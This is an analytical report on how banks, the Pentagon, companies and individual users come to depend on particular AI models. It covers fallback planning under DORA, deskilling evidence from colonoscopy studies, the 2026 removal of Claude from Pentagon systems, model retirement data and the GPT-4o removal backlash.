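For some functions, the safest choice is not to rely on AI at all. Banks are not allowed to pay people under sanctions, so a bank whose only check is a model has to stop all payments when the model is unavailable. The bank can avoid this if it keeps checking names against the sanctions list with ordinary software and uses the model only to add warnings. Before a company covered by DORA signs a contract for a critical service, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but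 it may still choose a supplier that is hard to replace.

### Why a second model may fail together with the first

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. They give no data, but the bank could plausibly have this problem. Its main model and its backup may run in the same cloud company's data centres. If the two models were trained on similar data, both may miss the same new kind of fraud, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake. A government order may also cover both models. In June 2026, customers could replace Fable 5 with an older Claude model only because the order didn't apply to everything Anthropic sold.

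A backup can also fail because too many people need it at once. When a popular model becomes unavailable, its customers turn to the same few alternatives, whose developers may not have enough chips to serve them all.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can greatly increase the time the bank is without both the main model and the backup. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the bank is without both for about 53 minutes a year. If one in ten of the main model's failures has a cause that also stops the backup, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The bank's old rules and its analysts are less likely than a second model to share the main model's faults, which is a good reason to keep them even if they perform worse on an ordinary day.

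### Keeping the fallback usable

The bank's eight remaining analysts can't check 2,000 alerts a day. If another 20 former analysts work elsewhere in the bank and have kept up their training, the bank can call them back and check 1,400 a day. It can also relax the rules for small payments until alerts fall to 1,400 a day, and accept slightly more fraud for a few days. If its fallback is a second AI supplier, it should pay to reserve capacity.

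The fallback also needs to stay current. If nobody has updated the old rules since March, they will miss newer scams. The analysts need working logins and an up-to-date manual, which the retailer lacked when it tried to replace its agent.

Somebody on duty must have the authority to switch to the fallback. If the night manager has to wake a director who will have to explain thousands of delayed payments, the manager will probably wait to see whether the problem goes away. The bank should decide in advance who has this authority, including on weekends, just as a developer would when planning for a withdrawal.

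A drill shows whether all this works. The bank turns the model off, runs the fallback on real payments mixed with some invented frauds, and measures how long the switch takes and how many frauds get through. The bank should occasionally run a long drill, because a short one may not reveal a lack of capacity. If the eight analysts work without the model for two hours, they fall only about 130 alerts behind, which they can clear later. After a week they would be 11,200 behind.

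### What financial companies must test

DORA makes some of this compulsory and sets testing requirements. Its rules on outside technology services would normally cover a hosted model that screens payments.

| What the company must test | How often |
|---|---|
| Plans for continuing and recovering its work | At least yearly, and after substantive changes to critical systems |
| Switching between its main systems and its backup capacity (all but the smallest companies) | As part of those tests |
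| Plans for leaving the supplier of a critical or important service | Periodically |

A supplementary European Union regulation sets simpler rules for some smaller companies. They must test their backup and restoration procedures at least once a year, and the tests must show that the business can survive until critical operations resume.

An exit plan must let the company leave its supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a realistic, documented plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function, and the plan must account for persistent interruptions, poor service and unexpected termination. DORA also required the EU's financial supervisors to draft standards under which continuity tests would cover a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political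 risks in its home country. The suspension of Fable 5 is a good example of such a risk for a European bank.

These rules leave room for weak tests. A company might restore its service from a backup held by the same supplier and think it has tested its exit. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* explains that this proves little, because in a forced exit the company may have limited access to the old system and nowhere ready to move to. The European Commission also requires companies to keep enough skill to oversee their suppliers. Overseeing a payment-screening service takes less skill than screening payments by hand, so a bank could meet this requirement and still have nobody who could take over the screening.

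### Whether people keep their skills

An analyst is a useful fallback only if she can still spot fraud after a year of relying on the model. The best-known evidence on whether people keep such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021, and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. After the introduction, doctors used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it (design described in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19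 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. They found no significant change in the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy or in the number of advanced adenomas.

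The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Patients weren't the same before and after, and Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

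van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job. They think this is harmless if hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI fails, and recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate checks on performance with and without it. Replying to them and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis and that controlled trials should test it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills.

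A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

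| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's change was statistically significant. But the uncertainty is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate may have fallen to about 23%, a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

Both results may also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would help a hospital that gives up AI permanently more than one that suddenly loses it, because patients need the fallback to work in the first few days.

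### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when such losses become severe. Their mathematical model has two variables that change over time: human capability *H* and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1. The AI's own capability, *K*, is fixed. Human capability changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 - *H*)(1 - *D*) - *βHD*

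The first part of the right-hand side is learning, at a rate set by *α*. People learn only from work they still do themselves, and they learn slowly if they have little skill to build on. The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, lets them relearn from almost nothing. The last part is forgetting, at a rate set by *β*. Delegation follows a second equation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* - *H*)*D*(1 - *D*) + *δD*²(1 - *D*)

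People delegate more when AI is better than they are (with sensitivity *γ*) and when others around them delegate (with strength *δ*). As they delegate, they practice less and become less capable, which makes further delegation more attractive.

Park and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 people following these rules. When *K* was below 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. Capability fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and to 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. They call 0.85 the critical threshold, although it ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the other settings. Improving the AI can therefore leave people much less capable. Their name for this paradox comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

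They also tested a rule that people must do some of their work without AI. With *K* at 0.90, the results were:

| Work done without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In Park and colleagues' results, a 20% requirement leaves human capability at 0.305, less than a third of the maximum. This is 92% higher than with no requirement, but it is not the majority of capability that they claim the requirement preserves. Only the 40% requirement keeps capability above half of the maximum.

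All of these figures come from a model, and the data behind them are weak. The researchers set the forgetting rate using one finding each from studies of students using GPT-4, the Polish doctors, drivers using satellite navigation and airline pilots. A rate of 0.02 a week gives a loss of 1 - e^(-0.02 × 12), or 21%, over 12 weeks, which matches the relative fall in Poland because the researchers chose the rate to match it.

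Park and colleagues' main test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. Their model accounted for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. But it used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the last scores date from before ChatGPT's release. The fit therefore provides almost no evidence about AI, and they acknowledge that nobody has observed the threshold.

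The bank shouldn't adopt 20% as a target on this evidence, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The bank can measure how accurate its analysts are without the AI and give them more practice if their accuracy falls. In the mathematical model, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts recovery time from about 78 units to 28. Training programmes and good manuals can raise *ε*, so they are worth maintaining even for work that people rarely do by hand.

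### How much idle capacity is worth paying for

Suppose that updating the old rules and keeping 20 former analysts in practice costs the bank $1 million a year. If the bank lost the model, arranging a replacement would take time, and the interruption would cost $6 million without this fallback or $1 million with it. The fallback saves $5 million per interruption, so it pays for itself if the bank expects at least one every five years. If drills suggest the fallback would work only half the time, the bank would need to expect at least one every two and a half years.

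A partial fallback may be better value. Suppose the bank could protect only wages and large business payments for $300,000 a year, and save $3 million per interruption. That is worthwhile if interruptions happen at least once a decade. Extending the fallback to all payments would cost another $700,000 a year and save another $2 million per interruption, which is worthwhile only if interruptions happen at least every three years or so. DORA allows a similar compromise for central securities depositories, the institutions that record who owns shares and bonds. Each needs a second site, but it may offer a reduced service if that is enough for critical operations.

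If an interruption costs customers $10 million in missed rent, late wages and lost sales, on top of the bank's own losses, the full fallback is worth having even if interruptions happen only once every 15 years. A bank that ignores its customers' losses will spend too little on fallbacks, which is a reason for the law to require them for critical services.

The bank can also use this capacity to check the model. When analysts judge some payments without seeing the model's score, the bank can compare their decisions with the model's and investigate the differences. This keeps the analysts in practice and may reveal that the model has started to make mistakes.

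## How fast organisations come to depend on a model

The US Department of Defense took seven months to stop using an AI model that it had run on its classified networks for little more than a year. The president had ordered it to stop, and it had several rival models to choose from. As with the bank's fraud scores, connecting a new model was easy, and most of the work was in changing what people had built around the old one.

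### What ties an organisation to a model

If the bank's AI supplier retires the model that screens payments, the shared internal service lets an engineer connect a different one in minutes. The rest of the work of withdrawing the old model is spread across many people.

| What depends on the old model | What the bank has to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Adjust instructions that suited the old model, and check the new one's answers | Engineers and fraud analysts |
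| Connected software | Find and adapt every program that uses the model's output | Several departments |
| Security approval | Review the new model and its supplier | Security and compliance staff |
| Staff habits | Learn which of the new model's answers to distrust | Everyone who uses it |
| Contracts | Negotiate a new agreement, and find out which other suppliers' products contain the old model | Lawyers and purchasing staff |

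Most of these obstacles to switching models grow with use, but security approval doesn't. The bank has to review a new model in full even if it used the old one for only a week. If approval takes a year, the bank depends on its model from the first day, unless it has already approved a second one.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model, Claude, approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Pentagon staff used Claude to search intelligence reports and write code. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent and had no connection to weapons.

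The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the military six months to replace Claude. The formal designation followed on March 5. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the government had never given that designation to an American company.

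Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been August 27. A memo of March 6 gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2, and a nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, which moved it to September 29. The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21, and that order was less than a page long, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

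The March memo allowed exemptions for critical missions that had no viable alternative (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). It also gave priority to removing Anthropic's products from systems that support missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. That makes sense if Anthropic is a security threat, but a faulty replacement could do the most damage in those same systems.

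The software around Claude was harder to change than the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system, a source told Air Force Times in March. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said the department would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran.

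Many users didn't want to change. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and others put off the move because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to move completely to another supplier or keep a quick way back. The choice was hard because Anthropic was challenging the ban in court and a judge could have ordered the government to undo the removal. An appeals court upheld the ban in late September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

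Experienced users had also learned where Claude tended to go wrong. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. If she is right, people are most likely to miss errors in the first weeks after a change, when engineers are also still fixing the new system.

Contractors had trouble even listing what they had to remove. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that companies might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

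### Whether the removal went well

By late August the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said "about 90%" of classified systems had moved. The two figures may measure different things, but they suggest that the last tenth was slow. In early October officials confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

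Michael said that the transition had "been great", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in saying the transition went well, because Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

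The BBC's sources disagree with officials about when the military stopped using Claude. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to the Taiwanese news report *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). These people described work on satellite images, drone footage and possible targets, which is what Maven does. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had changed Maven's standard model while some users or connected programs kept the old one, but only usage records could settle the question.

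Even by the BBC's account, the removal took a little over seven months, well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. His estimate was for replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. OpenAI had also announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's declaration. A company with a slower approval process and without that political pressure might take longer to replace a model it had used for just as long.

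### What happens when a developer retires a model

AI developers often retire old models, and customers have to move by the shutdown date or lose the service. To study how customers respond, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program's code). Kim found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026 that seemed relevant and matched 5,139 of them to the official retirement of a model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found that only 62% were real moves away from a retired product, so Kim adjusted the main estimates to allow for the false matches.

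An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84). The typical delay was 39 days. Of the late moves, 27% came within a month of the shutdown. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones.

Kim overstates the evidence in describing the late movers as applications that had already started to fail. Of the late moves in the checked sample, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and most of the rest were tidying up. So about a third of all moves were clearly repairs after a shutdown. Some of the other projects may not have been in use.

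When programs did break, most returned an error. In about 8% of the moves, the program hid the error and carried on. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Other programs kept failing after the developer changed the model's name, because the new model rejected settings that the old one had accepted.

Longer notice seems to help, though not reliably.

| Retired product | Days of notice | Moves made after shutdown |
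|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's regression, doubling the notice is associated with about 60% lower odds of moving late. But the only clear success in the table is the Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. Customers had to rewrite their programs to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead however much notice they had. A year's notice might do less for an ordinary model that customers can replace by changing a name in their programs.

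The amount of work needed to move to a new model depends on what people have built. A program that only sends prompts typically needed six new lines of code, while one in which a model works as an agent needed 63. Programs built on fine-tuned models (models that customers have trained further on their own data) needed almost 700, because that training doesn't carry over to a new model.

Many engineers recommend an abstraction layer, which is shared code like the bank's internal service. Only 3% of the moves were in projects that already had one, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% of those in projects without one. Kim concludes that a layer at least makes the change smaller, but projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without added eight. Projects with layers are probably more complicated to begin with, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the layers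 help.

Projects didn't become more punctual with experience. Among the 85 that went through at least two retirements, the share of late moves was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner. Very few projects tested the new model; 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

The study covers only public code, and only projects that moved off the old model and named it when they did, so it leaves out projects that never recovered. Companies with paying customers may well be more careful than the average project on GitHub, but that should be checked, not assumed.

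### Replacing a model that handles five million chats a month

Verint, a company that makes customer service software, planned its move from Claude 3 Haiku before the model's retirement date. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), written by Verint engineers, describes the process. One Verint product used the model to answer questions from call centre staff, in about 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Verint has more than a dozen products that use AI models, and each has to change models about once a year.

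Many models failed Verint's internal review for bias, privacy, licensing and cost, leaving 11. Two open-weight models from OpenAI couldn't reliably produce the format Verint's software needed. The engineers dropped three more because they weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and another because it was too slow.

The engineers used an AI model to grade the answers for accuracy, but the best version of the grader passed about 38% of the wrong answers to Verint's own questions. Three people therefore graded a sample by hand, and the engineers used the results to correct for the grader's mistakes. They can reuse this sample the next time they change models, so later changes should take less work.

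Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for most of the work. It was the cheapest of the five finalists and the only one available in every region. Its share of correct answers on Verint's own questions was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's (90% interval 4 to 16). It couldn't process files, so Verint chose an Amazon model for that.

The prompt was a minor problem. The engineers tried rewriting it by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the one they had written for Claude. Review, output format and regional availability ruled out more models than the prompt did. But the task was fairly simple, with documents to answer from and a clear idea of a correct answer. Prompts for an agent that carries out long tasks may not transfer as well.

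### How often companies change supplier

Most customers stay with the developer that retired their model. In Kim's data, 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different developer, and another 16% kept the first developer and added a second. Customers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave than other customers.

A survey of companies gives a similar figure. Over a year, 11% of teams changed supplier, 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% changed nothing. These figures come from *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), for which the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed just over 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. Costa was still citing the first two figures in 2026, though they date from mid-2025. Eleven percent of 150 is about 17 teams, so even with a perfectly random sample the true share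 could be anywhere from 7% to 17%. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which its survey ranked first in the market, so it benefits if customers rarely change supplier.

Market shares changed much faster than this. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, a copy of Menlo's press release, puts OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023 and 25% in mid-2025. Companies' total spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the last six months of that period. More than half of the spending was therefore new and could go to any supplier without anyone moving existing work. A developer can lose its lead this way while its older customers remain as dependent on it as before.

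Price persuades some companies to move. In an earlier Menlo survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, 44% of organisations gave price as a reason for adopting a new model, about as many as gave security or performance. Verint moved most of a large product to another developer's cheaper model, although the retirement of its old model had forced it to choose. But a low price often isn't enough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, when OpenAI was charging about 27 times as much for the comparable o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) reports that use of open-weight models then grew sharply, but so did use of closed ones. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, thinks that switching costs helped to protect the established developers, along with trust, bundled products and private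 data.

Companies can also stop using a model quickly when they have a strong enough reason. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investor stopped using Claude for defence work within days of the Pentagon's ban. They were still looking for a replacement, so they may have lost something by stopping. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Lockheed Martin had a good reason to reassure its main customer, but its forecast is plausible for a company that already used other models.

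### Dependence on AI itself

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of any dispute with its developer. By October it was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If one developer withdraws its model, another's can probably take over. But rival models don't help if the Pentagon has to stop using AI for a task, perhaps because all the models share a serious fault.

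Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Planning that many strikes every day without AI would keep about 700 people at work at any one time, because a new team of 50 would have to start each morning. Sankar sells the software and may be exaggerating. But Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, also told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, a scale no earlier campaign had matched. Without AI, the military would have to find hundreds of trained planners or strike far fewer targets.

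Having several suppliers may even make an organisation more dependent on AI. Managers who know they can always switch to another model have less reason to pay to maintain manual skills or old software. Verint compared 11 AI models for its call centre product and considered no other kind of option.

Some managers are increasing this dependence on purpose. One US official told Vincent they refused to look at any work that staff hadn't run through AI at least once, partly to make staff learn how to use it. In March, Pentagon staff who lost access to Claude could still do some of their searches in Excel. If nobody practises working without AI, doing so will get harder every year, though changing suppliers will be no harder than before.

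## How fast individual users come to depend on a model

When a model becomes unavailable, a company can pay engineers and lawyers to arrange a replacement, but someone who uses a chatbot at home has to find one alone. That person may also be losing something that engineers can't supply.

### Work, habit and attachment

Suppose a freelance translator has used the same chatbot for a year. It drafts her translations, and she has learned which instructions work best with it. She also opens it thirty times a day without much thought, to check a recipe or an actor's name. She has given it a name, and in the evenings she tells it about her divorce.

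If the developer withdraws the model, a translator who relies on it for drafts and has grown attached to it works more slowly until she finds another that drafts as well and learns how to instruct it. She also keeps reaching for a chatbot out of habit, but almost any other would do. Her attachment is harder to deal with because it is to this particular model, and even a more capable one may feel like a stranger. The developer can protect her work and her habit by having a good replacement ready, but it may not be able to do much about her attachment.

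Chatbot use can be a hard habit to break, and some people go back to it after deciding to stop. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums about the harms of AI, one of them devoted to chatbot addiction. About 15% of posts were mainly about addiction, dependence or chatbots displacing relationships, and another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support. People join these forums because they are worried, so the percentages don't show how common these problems are among users in general.

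People can come to rely on a model for work within months. Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023, four months after its release, and Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine (Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). Attachment also seems to build over weeks or months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 people whose relationships with chatbots generally grew gradually, though the pattern varied considerably between people.

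### How quickly people took up the models

ChatGPT had about twelve times as many weekly users in September 2026 as in late 2023. The figures in the table are OpenAI's, as reported in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* and the company's own *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

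| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The September figure covers all of OpenAI's users, but Sacra reports that in November the company's consumer product lead gave the same number for ChatGPT alone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and passed 1 billion monthly users. CNA reports in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first month and a half.

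None of these numbers measures dependence. A person who asks ChatGPT one question counts as much as the translator. Google counts monthly users and includes use of the Gemini app across all its products, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. Meta counts accounts, some of which people may have opened and never used again. To estimate dependence, a developer would need to know what people use the model for, whether they have an alternative, and how they cope when it is unavailable.

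### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notifying users in advance. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it and old conversations opened in the new model (Willison, 2025).

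The protest began within hours. Some people wrote that the change had disrupted their routines, and others cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

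On August 8 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. By August 12 it was back by default for all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits. OpenAI could reverse the removal because it had made the change to simplify a product, not to respond to a danger.

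Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get answers from it. On September 27, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. This partly withdrew GPT-4o from people who used it mainly for such conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that later models now had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

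The 0.1% figure probably understates how much the retirement affected users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1% would be 900,000 people, or fewer if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users. Only paying users had regained access to GPT-4o, so if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. Most people who didn't mind the change had already moved to newer models, so those who remained were likely to be the ones who minded most.

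### What the protesters wrote

Researchers have studied the protest mostly through posts on the social network X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and labelled all of them.

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment, such as calling the model a friend | 402 | 27% |
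| Practical dependence, such as a business built around it | 192 | 13% |
| Both (included in the rows above) | 93 | 6.3% |

Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, so a replacement that did the same work might still have disappointed those users. About two-thirds of all the posts expressed neither dependence nor attachment. Many people were angry about having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words like "forced", 16 (52%) also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about choice. Lai treats that difference as suggestive because the group of 31 posts is so small.

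*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English posts from August 8 and 9 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to Japanese culture placing more emphasis on relationships. But almost a third of the English posts were jokes, memes and other items that fitted no category, compared with 14% of the Japanese posts. Without those, the shares are 91% and 56%. The gap is still large, but it could also reflect differences in who was posting in each language on those days. The difference between Lai's 27% and Naito's 38% for English posts also shows how much the result depends on the sample and the definition of attachment.

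The largest study, by Wu, covers the whole campaign. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
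| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider benefits to society | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons against one person's judgement on 200 posts, and has not yet checked the sorting of users' demands in the same way.

Posts by protesters can't show how common attachment is. Wu's data came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, and each account posted about ten times on average. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use a hashtag supporting its predecessor, and people who grieved in private don't appear in the data. Some who posted may have exaggerated. To find out how many users were attached, OpenAI would have had to survey a random sample of them, preferably before it announced the removal.

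### What happens when access stops

A few studies have looked at what people do without a model, which is better evidence of dependence than what they post online. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to spend four working days without language models and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks and abandoned others. They found searching the web hard work and felt they were imposing when they asked colleagues for help. Several accepted lower standards, including one who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. But they also understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own, and two found that other people helped them more than a chatbot would have.

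The participants knew the models would be back on the fifth day, so they could put off difficult work until then. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment due. The study therefore probably understates the early disruption from a withdrawal with no end date. In a longer withdrawal, though, people would also have time to relearn how to search or to find colleagues they could ask.

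Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a much larger test, although it is now mainly of historical interest. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service on April 1, 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it back at the end of the month. Researchers used public GitHub records to compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries.

| Study | Programmers | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
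| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Over 36,000 | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | No systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output; less experienced ones produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

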